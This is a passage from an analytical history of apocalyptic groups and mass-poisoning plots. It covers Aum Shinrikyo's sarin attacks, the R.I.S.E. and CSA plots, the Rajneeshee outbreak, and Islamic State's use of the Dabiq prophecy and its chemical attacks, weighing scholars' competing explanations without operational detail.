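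Aum's members also investigated ideas from science fiction, such as plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines that could cause earthquakes. They were more successful with chemical weapons, and in 1993 they produced sarin, a nerve agent. Asahara began to mention sarin in his sermons, and his followers sang songs in praise of it.

### Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum first killed people with sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, on the night of 27 June 1994. Aum targeted three judges due to rule on a dispute over land it had tried to buy. The attack killed seven people, or eight by The Strategist's count, and injured more than 500. Wessinger reports that two of the judges died, whereas The Strategist states that all three survived. That same night, Asahara and about a hundred followers met in a Tokyo restaurant to found their own government, with ministries and Asahara as its sacred ruler.

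Police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a salesman who had raised the alarm and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. They never charged him, but newspapers treated him as guilty. Aum meanwhile kept attacking people it regarded as enemies. In December 1994 its head of security killed a man in Osaka with another nerve agent because Aum's leaders thought the victim was a police informer.

On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* linked the Matsumoto attack to a gas leak near Aum's headquarters in the village of Kamikuishiki. At the end of February, Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, a businessman whose sister had left the group, and he died while they were interrogating him. Police connected Aum to the abduction and prepared to search its buildings. Asahara learned that a raid was likely and on 18 March ordered an attack on Tokyo.

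Two days later, during the morning rush hour, five members released sarin on subway trains serving Kasumigaseki station, in the middle of Tokyo's government district. Most recent accounts put the death toll at thirteen. Wessinger gives twelve, as do US State Department figures cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. More than 5,000 people were hurt or sought medical help. Twenty years later, *Cult attraction* (Ito, 2015) reported that some survivors still had blurred vision, impaired speech or post-traumatic stress disorder, and that a few were bedridden.

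Police raided Aum's centres across the country on 22 March and found Asahara in a hidden compartment at Kamikuishiki in May. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the members left. Courts convicted more than a hundred people, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in July 2018. About a thousand people stayed with successor groups, which have renounced violence.

### Persistence, loyalty and police caution

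Danzig was struck by how often Aum returned to biological weapons after they had failed. The programme's results in 1991 showed that its members were incompetent, but three years later they killed people in Matsumoto. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be a warning of a later one that succeeds. Asahara blamed the biological failures on American officials, who he said had exaggerated the danger of such weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

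Bleek argues that each crime also made the next one easier. After the inner circle hid a body, killing a defector was a smaller step, and after that killing, members of the circle could not leave without risking prosecution. In little more than a year they went from strangling one man to attempting to poison large numbers of strangers, and they showed few signs of being troubled by the scale.

Asahara promoted people more for devotion and for enduring extreme ascetic practices than for competence. His senior disciples competed for his favour by proposing people to kill. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a summary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) of its Danzig study, reports that the disciples also exaggerated the progress of their own weapons projects. This loyalty made Aum hard to discover because it kept the secret inside a small group, but it also made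 the weapons programme less effective by depriving it of honest criticism.

Fair Observer is right that many leading members were enthusiastic believers, but by 1994 Aum was also holding people by force. Members who tried to leave risked kidnapping, drugging and imprisonment in freight containers. In January 1994 Hideaki Yasuda and another former member broke into the headquarters to rescue Yasuda's sick mother. Asahara told Yasuda to kill the other man or die himself, and Yasuda strangled him. A court later gave Yasuda a suspended sentence because he had acted under threat of death.

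The police had several chances to stop Aum, and Danzig and colleagues called their pursuit of the group "remarkably lax". An Aum badge was found in the Sakamotos' home after they disappeared, but Aum claimed that someone had planted it. Wessinger explains that Japanese police rarely investigated religious organisations, in reaction to the government's abuses before and during the Second World War. Japan also had no national investigative force, and the Tokyo police could not search Aum's headquarters at Kamikuishiki because it was in another prefecture.

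The limited police action still disrupted Aum's weapons work considerably. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on it. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming. They dismantled their weapons facilities and did not restart the biological programme until 1992.

Fear of a raid led Aum to stop work in 1990 but to attack in 1995. By 1995 Aum had a weapon that worked and many more murders to hide, which would explain the difference. Bleek favours responding firmly to a group's early and lesser crimes, and the comparison supports him, though it rests on only two events.

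Danzig compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded (CNAS, 2011). The comparison fits Aum, but a single case doesn't show how many such groups are dangerous.

### Why Aum turned to violence

Scholars agree on most of these events but disagree about what drove them. The World Religions and Spirituality Project attributes them mainly to causes inside the group: Asahara's demand for total obedience, his violent training methods, and his teaching that divided the world into friends and enemies of the truth. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion whose research the project draws on heavily, likewise studies Aum as an extreme case of religious violence, not simply as a terrorist or criminal group.

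The order of events strongly supports this view of how the killing began. The beatings, Majima's death and Taguchi's murder all happened between the autumn of 1988 and February 1989. The hostile newspaper series and the association of victims' families did not appear until October 1989. Aum also provoked many of its later conflicts, for instance by hiding its identity when it bought land and refusing to compromise with its neighbours. But authoritarian leadership does not by itself explain why Aum moved from murdering people who threatened it to attacking the general public, or why it did so in 1990.

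Other scholars give more weight to pressure from outside. *Violence and New Religious Movements* compares Aum with the Peoples Temple, an American group of whom more than 900 died in Guyana in 1978. The article attributes the violence to a combination of cognitive dissonance and "perceived pressure". Aum's members expected to save the world, but they saw it rejecting them in the election, in the press and in disputes over land. Asahara relieved this conflict by teaching that the world was evil.

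Some of this pressure was real. Hundreds of reporters followed Aum to Ishigaki and asked members whether they planned to kill themselves, and in August 1990 residents of the village of Namino tried to block buses bringing Aum members there. But the article is wrong to argue that police raids on Aum's compounds three days before the subway attack helped to provoke it, because the main raids came two days after the attack. The only earlier raid was on Aum's Osaka centre on 19 March, the day after Asahara gave his order. Fear of a raid did matter, though.

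The argument that outside pressure drove Aum to violence is more plausible if it is about the pressure members perceived, since Aum's reactions were far out of proportion to what outsiders did to it. But this version is also much closer to the argument that the causes were internal. Aum's leaders were hiding two deaths before the press took much interest in the group, and people who are hiding a murder will feel threatened by an ordinary inquiry. The perceived pressure was therefore partly a result of the violence it is supposed to explain.

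Wessinger puts more emphasis on failure, arguing that Aum became violent because it was fragile and could not achieve its most important goal, creating Shambhala. Aum needed 30,000 renunciants but never had more than about 1,250. Two rival new religions were also doing better at recruiting educated young people in the cities.

Her explanation fits the beginning well, because Asahara's frustration with his disciples came before the first beatings. It also fits the spring of 1990, when a humiliating public failure immediately preceded the first attempts at mass killing. It fits the later period less well, because Aum was growing again while it was making sarin and killing dissidents. It gained almost as many renunciants in the eighteen months to mid-1994 as it had in its first five years, though the total was still far short of 30,000.

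Wessinger adds that Asahara needed weapons because a Buddha could not be wrong. The Armageddon he had predicted had to happen, so his scientists would have to cause it. This explanation is persuasive for 1995 but less so for 1990, when Aum began its weapons programme, because the predicted war was then at least nine years away and nothing had yet shown the prophecy to be false.

Failure alone explains little of Aum's violence, since most movements fall short of their goals and very few kill anyone. Asahara blamed the public for Aum's failures, and he had followers who would not contradict him. He could instead have blamed his methods, which were too harsh for most people, or settled for a smaller movement. The best explanation is probably that Aum's failures created the crisis and its leadership turned the crisis into violence. Outside opposition then affected whom Aum attacked, and when,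 more than whether it attacked at all.

### Was the subway attack meant to start Armageddon?

Asahara had predicted that Armageddon would come in 1995, and *Violence and New Religious Movements* interprets the subway attack as an attempt to bring it about. The World Religions and Spirituality Project considers it more likely that Aum was trying to disrupt the police. Wessinger agrees that the immediate purpose was to prevent a police raid.

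The evidence favours the second explanation. Asahara gave the order when he learned that a raid was likely, and the police headquarters stood next to the worst-hit station. Aum also seems to have planned its war for later in the year. A notebook belonging to Kiyohide Hayakawa, one of its leaders, contained plans for a coup in November 1995, and Ikuo Hayashi, a surgeon who took part in the subway attack, testified that Aum had planned to fight an urban guerrilla war that month. An attack in March exposed the group eight months early. If the aim was to stop the raid, the attack delayed it by two days at most.

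The Matsumoto attack had a similarly practical purpose, to stop three judges from ruling against Aum. The biological attacks of 1990 and 1993, which harmed nobody, look more like attempts to punish society as a whole. Aum's deadliest attacks were thus meant to protect it from the courts and the police.

The apocalyptic belief still mattered. A criminal gang that expected a police raid would normally destroy the evidence or run away. Aum had sarin because it had spent years preparing for a final war, and its members were willing to release it among commuters because they believed these people were already damned and might even benefit from dying. Some of the attackers may have seen no conflict between the two purposes. Kenichi Hirose, who released sarin on one of the trains, told a court that "in the end, we were going to build a kingdom of Aum".

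Nobody knows whether Aum would have carried out a larger attack in November if the police had not intervened. Hayakawa's notebook and Hayashi's testimony show that it intended to, but many of its other plans, including the earthquake machine, came to nothing.

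## Two American poisoning plots: R.I.S.E. and the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord

Aum Shinrikyo had more than a thousand full-time members and a great deal of money. Two American groups with a tiny fraction of those resources also meant to poison people on a huge scale, but the authorities stopped both first. Two college students started R.I.S.E. in Chicago in late 1971, and it lasted about two months. The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord (CSA), an armed Christian community on the Missouri-Arkansas border, lasted about fifteen years, until federal agents besieged it in 1985.

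### R.I.S.E. and its sixteen survivors

Allen Schwandner was 19 and Steven Pera was 18 when police arrested them. Schwandner had set out the group's ideas in a six-page manifesto. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that describes it. Schwandner wrote that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that the only way to save the environment was to kill everyone except a select group who would live in harmony with nature. These survivors would agree on how to solve the world's problems, and their children would repopulate the planet. He wanted sixteen of them, in eight couples. One informant told police that the R in the group's name stood for Reconstruction, the S for Society and the E for Extermination, but could not remember what the I stood for.

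R.I.S.E. was a secular case of catastrophic millennialism. It was also partly avertive, since the killing was supposed to prevent the ruin of nature. Torres would class the two students, Pera and Schwandner, as ecoterrorists, but unlike James Lee or Ted Kaczynski, they wanted to kill nearly everyone. Their goal fell short of omnicide because they planned to survive.

Edward Hanrahan, the state's attorney, described the motive differently. He told reporters that members would be immunised so that they could survive and form "a new master race", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Poison plot alleged*. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a survey of a century of cases, reports that he called R.I.S.E. a white racist organisation. But according to the case study, the manifesto's criterion for choosing survivors was their opinions. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker,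 1999) attributes the plot to radical environmentalism and the drug culture of the 1960s, and does not mention race. The manifesto, which Schwandner wrote for his own use, is better evidence of his beliefs than a statement a prosecutor gave to the press within a day or so of the arrests.

Much less is known about how the two came to believe this. Koerner jokes that they must have thought of it during a "drug-fueled bout of sexual frustration". Police had already arrested Schwandner three times between September 1971 and January 1972, for theft and burglary among other things. The usual explanations of Aum's violence do not fit, because Carus describes no guru, commune, failed prophecy or hostile neighbours. Aum took about five years to go from yoga classes to its first murder, whereas Schwandner and Pera seem to have begun with the idea of mass killing.

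### How far R.I.S.E. got

The two founded the group in mid-November 1971. According to Tucker, they first intended to attack the whole world, and later reduced the target to the people of five states around Chicago. Even killing everyone in those states would have left most of humanity alive, and so would not have achieved what the manifesto called for. Either they thought of the smaller attack as a first step, or they had begun to adjust the plan to what they could imagine doing.

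Officials disagreed in public about how close Pera and Schwandner came to contaminating Chicago's water supply. Police believed they were "within a few days" of doing so. James Jardine, the city's water commissioner, said there had been "no overt act" and dismissed the story as rumour. The police wanted credit for a timely arrest, and Jardine did not want the public to be afraid of the water. Both statements could be true, because Carus reports that tests apparently confirmed the pair had a biological agent, but nobody showed that they had tried to release it. The press of the time treated them as fools, and Koerner notes that the later case study took them more seriously.

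In January 1972, a hospital where Pera had volunteered ordered him off the premises because his activities there alarmed the staff. Carus does not report that anyone at the hospital told the police. The police learned of the plot later that month, on 16 January, when two new recruits came to them, apparently horrified by what the founders were planning. Officers put a heavy guard on the city's water plants and arrested Pera and Schwandner two days later.

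The recruits had already started the inoculations meant to protect them, so they gave up places among the survivors to report the plot. Police thought that R.I.S.E. had only seven or eight members at the time, which means that about a quarter of the group informed on it. Schwandner needed sixteen people, and each person he told about the plan might go to the police. He also had little hold over them. They had known about the group for two months at most and, as far as anyone knows, had committed no crime together that would have kept them quiet, whereas Aum's inner circle had already hidden a death together before its first murder.

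Prosecutors charged Pera and Schwandner with conspiracy to commit murder. A court first set bail at $250,000, then lowered it to $50,000 for Pera and $40,000 for Schwandner, and both fled. They reached Cuba from Jamaica on a small plane. According to the FBI, they had hired it, but Petaque and Braden (1978), in the Chicago Sun-Times report *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?*, wrote that they had reportedly hijacked it. Cuba later imprisoned Schwandner for "counterrevolutionary activities". In 1978 six hijackers expelled from Cuba said he had died in prison four years earlier, and one of them described seeing the prison's director beat him in a drunken rage. Federal officials thought this was almost certainly true, although the witness had known the dead man by another surname. Carus lists Schwandner's fate as unknown.

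Pera returned to Chicago around the end of 1974 and gave himself up. He made a plea agreement and in June 1975 received five years' probation, which a court apparently ended after less than two years. The sentence was light for someone who had planned to kill most of humanity, but he had been 18 at the time of the plot, had turned himself in and had not hurt anyone.

### From a congregation to an armed camp

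James Ellison started his community in Missouri in about 1970, and it grew out of an ordinary Baptist congregation. In 1976 he bought a secluded farm on the Arkansas border, which members called Zarephath-Horeb. According to *The Covenant, The Sword and the Arm of the Lord*, the FBI's introduction to its files on the group, between 90 and 120 men, women and children belonged to it. Much of what is known about life there comes from Kerry Noble, a pastor who became Ellison's second-in-command. His memoir *Tabernacle of Hate* (Noble, 1998), written after he left prison, describes a small spiritual community that gradually moved from mainstream Christian beliefs to terrorism.

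In *Terror in the Name of God*, Stern reconstructed the steps using interviews with Noble. Ellison announced a revelation that the end times had begun. A prophetess living on the farm then told members to fuse "together in one body". They burned their family photographs, sold their wedding rings, pooled their earnings and destroyed their televisions. They also began collecting weapons because they expected an enemy to invade. Stern describes Noble in those years as gentle and frustrated, with a need to feel important that Ellison knew how to use.

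The CSA identified its enemies through Christian Identity, a theology it shared with other far-right groups. *Millenarian Aspects of 'White Supremacist' Movements* (Barkun, 1989) defines Christian Identity as the belief that white people of Western European descent are the direct descendants of the biblical tribes of Israel. CSA members also believed that Jews were descended from Satan and were working with the Antichrist, through bodies such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund, to set up a world government. They thought this alliance already controlled Washington.

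The CSA's members thought they would be "carrying out God's judgments" on people who had refused to repent. They did not claim that killing helped the victims, as Asahara did with his doctrine of *poa*. Both doctrines condemned enormous numbers of strangers, but the CSA's was simpler, requiring only a traditional belief in divine punishment and a list of the guilty.

### Failed dates and the wish to hurry God

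Ellison's group repeatedly expected the final battle on specific dates, and each time nothing happened. Stern reports that the leaders issued a new forecast after each failure and that members became more confident. They trained harder and bought more powerful weapons. This looks like the pattern that Festinger and his colleagues claimed to have found among Dorothy Martin's followers, except that the CSA armed itself instead of preaching.

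According to the FBI, the community had shrunk to fewer than 70 people by 1982, so between a fifth and two-fifths of its members had left, and possibly more. The confidence Stern describes was therefore that of the members who stayed. Yudkowsky's suggestion that doubters leave first did not fit Leland Jensen's sect, but it could well describe the CSA. Confirming this would take records of who left and why, since people might have left because of the failed dates, the guns, the new racial teaching or the poverty. Ellison's group had also found a human enemy to blame, which Jensen's never did, and this may have mattered more than the failed dates themselves.

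Noble gave Stern an unusually plain account of how members went from expecting the end to trying to cause it. They took the signs of Armageddon as an instruction to begin passing judgement on sinners. They believed God had set the original timetable, but thought he might use them to create Armageddon, and that it might come sooner if they acted first. "You get tired of waiting for what you think God is planning", Noble said. Of the people discussed so far, he is the clearest example of someone who wanted to hasten the end.

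Noble was speaking in or after 1998, long after he had rejected the movement, and former members often make their past beliefs sound more coherent than they were. But the group's actions support what he said. In 1983 and 1984, a member named Richard Wayne Snell murdered two people in Arkansas: a pawnshop owner he wrongly believed to be Jewish, and a black police officer. Noble himself carried a bomb into a church that welcomed gay people, intending to kill more than seventy worshippers, but did not go through with it. The CSA also acquired a large store of poison. According to Stern, members intended to put it into the water supplies of major cities and kill far more people than any modern terrorist group had killed before.

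That plan was more than a fantasy, because the group had obtained a poison for it, but the poison was still in storage when the authorities arrived. Noble's failure to bomb the church is also a reason for caution about how many members would have carried out a larger attack. Although he was the group's second-in-command and believed his intended victims deserved God's judgement, he left them alive.

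### The siege and the trials

On 19 April 1985 about two hundred federal and state officers surrounded the farm. Members had spent years preparing for an invasion like this. They had enough food for five years and had laid mines around the property, and Ellison wanted to fight.

Danny Coulson, who led the FBI's Hostage Rescue Team, persuaded Ellison that he would lose. Coulson told Noble, whom Ellison had sent out to negotiate, that a helicopter just over the hill would level the compound if anyone fired a shot. He also flattered the CSA by saying that the government regarded it as the best-trained civilian paramilitary group in the country. The FBI brought in Robert Millar, a prominent preacher of the racist right, to help with the talks. After about three days the members walked out, the women singing and carrying Bibles, and the men gave up their rifles. The surrender disappointed Millar,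 who says he had told Ellison that he would take up a gun himself if it came to a fight.

The surrender shows that a threat can work on an apocalyptic group whose members expect to survive the end. The CSA's members did not want to die in a battle they were sure to lose. The surrender also suggests that a group that has predicted a siege need not treat one as proof of its prophecy. Coulson had time and overwhelming force, and he offered a way out that humiliated no one. A frightened group with a weapon ready to use might have behaved differently, as Aum did when it expected a raid in 1995.

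When agents searched the compound, they found the poison along with machine guns, grenades and explosives. Stern does not suggest that the poison was the reason for the siege. Japanese police were similarly lucky with Aum in 1990.

Ellison and Noble both went to federal prison. In 1988 the government tried fourteen white supremacists, some of them CSA members, in Fort Smith, Arkansas. The charges included plotting to overthrow the government, and the jury acquitted all fourteen. The evidence that the CSA meant to poison cities therefore consists mainly of the poison itself and former members' accounts of it. Arkansas executed Snell for murder on 19 April 1995, exactly ten years after the siege began.

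### A mass poisoning without an apocalypse

While the CSA was storing poison, another religious group carried out a poisoning. The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Rajneesh, had settled in Wasco County, Oregon, and wanted political control of it. In 1984 some of them deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning that made hundreds of people ill. According to Tucker, they were trying to make opponents too sick to vote in a local election. Their aim was political, whatever Rajneesh taught about the future of the world.

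This limited aim made the attack less deadly. The plotters considered a more dangerous agent but rejected it because they feared a more serious disease would attract too much attention, and they only needed people to stay at home. Carus is clear that conscience had little to do with the decision. A group that wants to govern a county has reasons not to kill its inhabitants, but R.I.S.E. and the CSA had no such reasons, because they had already written off almost everyone they planned to poison.

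Mass poisoning therefore does not require an apocalyptic motive, though such a motive can remove a limit on how many people the poisoners are willing to kill. It does not make them better at poisoning. Of these three groups, only the Rajneeshees, who had an ordinary political goal, poisoned anybody. Three cases are too few to show that groups with practical goals are more effective poisoners, and Aum killed people while holding apocalyptic beliefs. But the Rajneeshees had a settled organisation that could keep a secret, which R.I.S.E. lacked. An Oregon official blamed the outbreak on unhygienic restaurant workers and dismissed the idea that it was deliberate. Investigators got credible evidence only a year later, after the commune had collapsed and former members had begun to talk. Its leaders fled and were eventually arrested.

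Such cases are rare. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a course text on weapons control, counts only six commonly cited incidents, including R.I.S.E. Carus searched public sources for the twentieth century and found 54 alleged cases of terrorist involvement with biological agents. In many of the 54, the terrorists never had any agents, and he could substantiate only 27. He adds that groups whose goal is mass killing itself are uncommon but do exist.

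Carus also argues that practical difficulty has probably restrained would-be poisoners more than morality has, since so many people have considered using disease as a weapon. This may be true of the people who start such plots, as Pera and Schwandner show no sign of moral hesitation and the Rajneeshees' caution was tactical. It is less true of the helpers they need. Two R.I.S.E. recruits stopped the group in January 1972, when the police thought it was days from an attack, because they did not want millions of people to die.

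## Islamic State and the prophecy of Dabiq

Police could break up groups the size of R.I.S.E. or Aum, but Islamic State (a Sunni Muslim militant organisation also called ISIS, ISIL or Daesh) held out for years against an international military coalition. From 2014 it ruled a large part of Syria and Iraq, and by one estimate 30,000 to 40,000 people had sworn loyalty to it. Its propaganda promised them a final battle against the infidels at Dabiq, a small town in northern Syria, but it lost the town in a few hours in October 2016.

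### What the prophecy says

The Qur'an contains little detail about the end of the world; most of it comes from hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad. Shah (2021), in *ISIS / Islamic State in Iraq and Syria*, quotes the hadith about Dabiq. Before the Last Hour, "the Romans" will land there or at nearby al-Amaq, and a Muslim army from Medina will meet them. A third of the Muslims will flee, a third will die, and the rest will win and then conquer Constantinople. Islamic State took the Romans to be the United States and its allies. In a separate prophecy, the infidels come from eighty nations. Believers also expect the Mahdi, a messianic redeemer, to appear.

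Most Sunnis paid little attention to such prophecies before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which books about the end times became bestsellers. Al-Qaeda's leaders, Osama bin Laden and Ayman al-Zawahiri, came from elite families that looked down on messianic speculation, and they hardly mentioned it in their propaganda. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian who founded al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, took it seriously. According to *Apocalypse delayed* (McCants, 2016), Zarqawi proclaimed that the fire he had lit in Iraq would blaze a trail to Dabiq.

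### From waiting for the Mahdi to building a state

American forces killed Zarqawi in June 2006. His successor, Abu Ayyub al-Masri, hurried to announce an Islamic state in Iraq that year because he expected the Mahdi soon and wanted a state ready to receive him. Oasis Center's *A tour of the Islamic State's history and ideology*, a review of McCants's book on the group, reports that al-Masri and his fellow leader several times ordered attacks against heavy odds because they believed the Mahdi would save them. By 2008 al-Qaeda regarded the new state as an embarrassment, and both leaders died in a raid in 2010.

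The next leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, kept the prophecies but moved the expected end of the world further into the future. In June 2014 his forces captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and declared a caliphate, a state claiming authority over all Muslims, with him as caliph. Turki al-Binali, the group's leading scholar, cited a hadith about twelve caliphs from Muhammad's tribe and argued that Baghdadi was one of them. Since all twelve had to rule before the world ended, the end could be a long way off. In official speeches, the group talked less about the Mahdi and more about the caliph, and Shah argues that this directed members' fervour into building the state.

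Postponing the expected apocalypse probably made the group more dangerous. Commanders who expect a miracle can be reckless, as al-Masri was, whereas Baghdadi's commanders had reason to hold cities, raise money and maintain an army. Asahara, by contrast, moved his predicted date for Armageddon closer while Aum was still arming.

The group kept telling its followers that the end was near. As late as May 2015, Baghdadi assured them that the final battles had begun. This fits awkwardly with a line of twelve caliphs, but it gave recruits a reason to come at once.

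### How the group used Dabiq

Islamic State gave the Dabiq prophecy little attention until 2014, when it was conquering northern Syria. That April its spokesman listed the town among places that Muslim armies would take in the end times. In July the group named its new English-language magazine *Dabiq*, and a few weeks later it captured the town. It had fought ferociously for Dabiq, although a Syrian opposition leader quoted in *ISIS Fantasies of an Apocalyptic Showdown in Northern Syria* (McCants, 2014) called the town "not important militarily".

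The group then dared its enemies to come to Dabiq. In an October video a British fighter on a hill above the town said, "We are waiting for you in Dabiq." In November its executioner, Mohammed Emwazi, murdered the American aid worker Peter Kassig there and said he was eagerly waiting for the rest of the American armies. Supporters on Twitter counted the countries that had joined the American bombing campaign and worked out how many more they needed to reach eighty.

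On their face, these were attempts to hasten the end, as was the group's treatment of the Yazidis, a religious minority whose women and girls it sold as slaves. Citing an obscure hadith about a slave girl, the group presented the return of slavery as a sign of the Last Hour. But slavery also rewarded its fighters, so the group could have wanted slaves first and then looked for a prophecy to justify taking them.

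Shah, drawing on McCants's book, reports that end-times propaganda was particularly persuasive to foreign fighters, who carried out an estimated 70 per cent of Islamic State's suicide attacks. The timing makes it hard to say how much the Dabiq prophecy helped to recruit them. Large numbers of Western Muslims had already gone to Syria in 2012 and 2013, before Islamic State emphasised the town. Another wave came in 2014, but Baghdadi also declared the caliphate that year, and some of the new arrivals wanted to live in an Islamic state more than they wanted to fight.

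### How much the apocalypse explains

In *The Failure of Prophecy and the Future of IS*, Dawson (2017) gives apocalyptic belief a large role in explaining Islamic State's conduct. He argues that people who think they are living in the last days lose their regard for human laws and norms, and that this partly explains the group's mass executions and sexual slavery.

Other scholars emphasise different motives. *How ISIS Will End* (Juergensmeyer, 2016) describes Islamic State as an uneasy coalition of three movements: one for Sunni power in Syria and Iraq, one for global jihad, and an apocalyptic cult. Villagers who had fled Islamic State told Juergensmeyer that their neighbours who supported it did so for political or economic advantage. He thinks that only some of the foreign fighters and few local Sunnis believed in the coming apocalypse, but that it was a dominant motive of the inner circle.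 Because the inner circle gave the orders, the belief could have been important without being widespread.

A better reason for doubt is that the group's other doctrines could justify mass killing on their own. *From Paper State to Caliphate* (Bunzel, 2015) identifies its two most prominent tenets as restoring the caliphate and extreme hostility to Shi'a Muslims, whom the group considered apostates deserving death. In 1801, followers of Wahhabism, the Arabian religious movement whose writings Islamic State relied on, had already killed several thousand people in the Shi'a holy city of Karbala. Zarqawi also had a practical reason for attacking the Shi'a. He explained in a 2004 letter that he wanted to provoke them into a civil war that would force Iraq's other Sunnis to join him.

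The motives overlapped, since Zarqawi also believed that the Shi'a were helping the Antichrist. But someone who wanted a caliphate and thought the Shi'a deserved to die could have supported most of the group's killing without expecting the world to end soon. Apocalyptic belief probably did more to attract foreigners and convince the leaders of their own importance than to determine whom the group killed.

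### The loss of the town

Islamic State began preparing excuses well before it lost the town of Dabiq. By the spring of 2015 coalition aircraft were bombing the group heavily, but no Western army had invaded. The eighth issue of its magazine, *Dabiq*, suggested that the prophesied battle might be delayed, and that a different prophecy, about a truce with the Romans, might be fulfilled first.

In September 2016 the group replaced its magazine *Dabiq* with *Rumiyah*, named after an old Arabic word for Rome. Shah suggests that it changed the name because it had been driven out of the town of Dabiq, but HeraldNet's *ISIS flees village where it prophesied doomsday battle* puts the change a month before the town fell. The leaders presumably saw the defeat coming. In mid-October the group told readers of its newsletter, *al-Naba*, that the coming fight was not the prophesied "greater battle of Dabiq",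 which would come later, according to a post by Bunzel reproduced in Zenpundit's *Cole Bunzel captures the Dabiq moment* (2016).

Two days after that post, on 16 October, Syrian rebels took the town with the help of Turkish tanks and aircraft. Islamic State put up little resistance. Its supporters pointed out that the Mahdi had not appeared and that eighty nations had not come. McCants objects that the group had left out the other preconditions when promoting the battle. Still, the excuse had some basis, because the Syrian rebels were not the Roman army in the hadith, and supporters had been counting towards eighty nations since 2014.

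Islamic State's leaders fought hard to capture Dabiq but later gave it up almost without a fight, so they were evidently unwilling to sacrifice an army to bring the prophecy about. They may have used the prophecy cynically, or they may have sincerely reinterpreted it and decided that this was the wrong battle. McCants leaves the question open, since only internal documents or senior defectors could settle it.

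Dawson writes that the loss of Dabiq had no discernible effect on the group's credibility among its supporters. The Counter Extremism Project's *Losing Dabiq* found that rival jihadists mocked the group and called its caliphate a fraud, while supporters online still insisted that the real battle was to come. Neither source measured how many people quietly lost interest. *Apocalypse, Later* compared the group's official media output in mid-2015 and early 2017 and found that it had fallen by about half. But the group was also losing cities, money and staff over that period, so the fall in output is weak evidence of the prophecy's effect.

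### What Dabiq adds to the evidence on failed prophecy

Dabiq is a poor test of what happens when a prophecy fails, because events never clearly refuted the prophecy. The hadith gave no date for the promised battle, which had been postponed rather than lost. Muslims outside the group also accept the hadith's source, which Kelly thinks helps a group survive a failed prophecy. Islamic State's followers could decide that their leaders had misidentified the battle and still trust the hadith.

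Al-Masri's prediction is a better test, because he expected the Mahdi soon and risked his fighters' lives on that belief, and the Mahdi did not come. The organisation nearly collapsed, though American troops and hostile Sunni tribes were a large part of the cause. The leaders who rebuilt it kept the belief but stopped relying on an imminent rescue and turned to conquest. Jensen's followers in Montana also learned from repeated failure, but they responded by forming committees and a choir.

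Dawson predicted in 2017 that Islamic State, or at least its ideology, would survive the loss of its caliphate. He listed four things that help believers cope with a failed prophecy: long exposure to the prophecy, preparation that required sacrifice, a quick and thorough explanation from leaders, and support from other members. He thought the group would do well on all four. It gave its explanation for Dabiq before the defeat.

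Dawson was right that Islamic State would survive. Nanninga (2019), in *Branding a Caliphate in Decline*, found that it had gone from governing territory back to guerrilla warfare and terrorist attacks. It also outlasted Baghdadi, who died in 2019. But Dawson based his prediction partly on the claim that most groups survive failed prophecies, and Kelly has seriously weakened that claim. Islamic State also had weapons, money and affiliates in other countries, any of which might explain its survival better than the way it handled a prophecy.

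The case also cannot show whether a failed prophecy makes a peaceful group violent, because Islamic State had been killing people on a large scale for years before it lost Dabiq.

### Chemical weapons

Islamic State made and used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. The fullest account of the Iraqi side is *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a summary by UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes. The programme recruited scientists, some from abroad, and tested poisons on prisoners. Its worst known attack was on 8 March 2016 at Taza Khurmatu, a Shi'a Turkmen town south of Kirkuk, where two children died and thousands of people sought treatment.

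Counts of the attacks vary. UNITAD lists Taza Khurmatu and at least twelve other possible attacks in Iraq, and UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* mentions unconfirmed reports of 35 more. The Los Angeles Times (2017) cites a consultancy's count of at least 52 uses of chemical weapons across Iraq and Syria. Investigators had identified more than 3,000 victims by late 2021, but few deaths are confirmed, fewer than Aum caused in its Tokyo subway attack.

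Most of this looks like ordinary warfare by a group with no scruples about its weapons. The attacks were mainly on or near the front lines, often against Kurdish troops. The group seems to have stopped making chemical weapons when it lost Mosul in mid-2017, according to *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017), although American intelligence believed it had set up a new cell elsewhere. Its leaders also kept quiet about the weapons, whereas Aum's members sang songs in praise of sarin. Islamic State's magazines and newsletter celebrated even small raids, but they did not mention chemical weapons in the issues that followed known attacks.

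Chapman (2017), in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, compares Islamic State with al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate, which was fighting in the same war and did not use chemical weapons. He attributes this to a long-running difference in strategy between Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The two groups also differed in how much they cared about the apocalypse, so the comparison cannot rule out a religious cause. Islamic State's predecessor carried out about twenty chemical attacks in 2006 and 2007, many of them on civilians, when al-Masri was expecting the Mahdi, so its history cannot rule out a religious cause either. But that campaign was part of a much larger wave of bombings, and it ended within a year.

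The attack on Taza Khurmatu fits the battlefield explanation less well. According to UN News, Baghdadi personally ordered it "with the purpose of causing as many casualties as possible". The authorities may also have stopped four attempts to use chemical weapons in Baghdad that summer. UNITAD found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers at Taza Khurmatu intended genocide against the Shi'a Turkmen, though it said the finding depends on also examining the group's other killings of Shi'a. If UNITAD is right, the attackers aimed to destroy a particular people whom the group had condemned long before it took an interest in Dabiq.

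## The Palm Springs clinic bombing and the wish for human extinction

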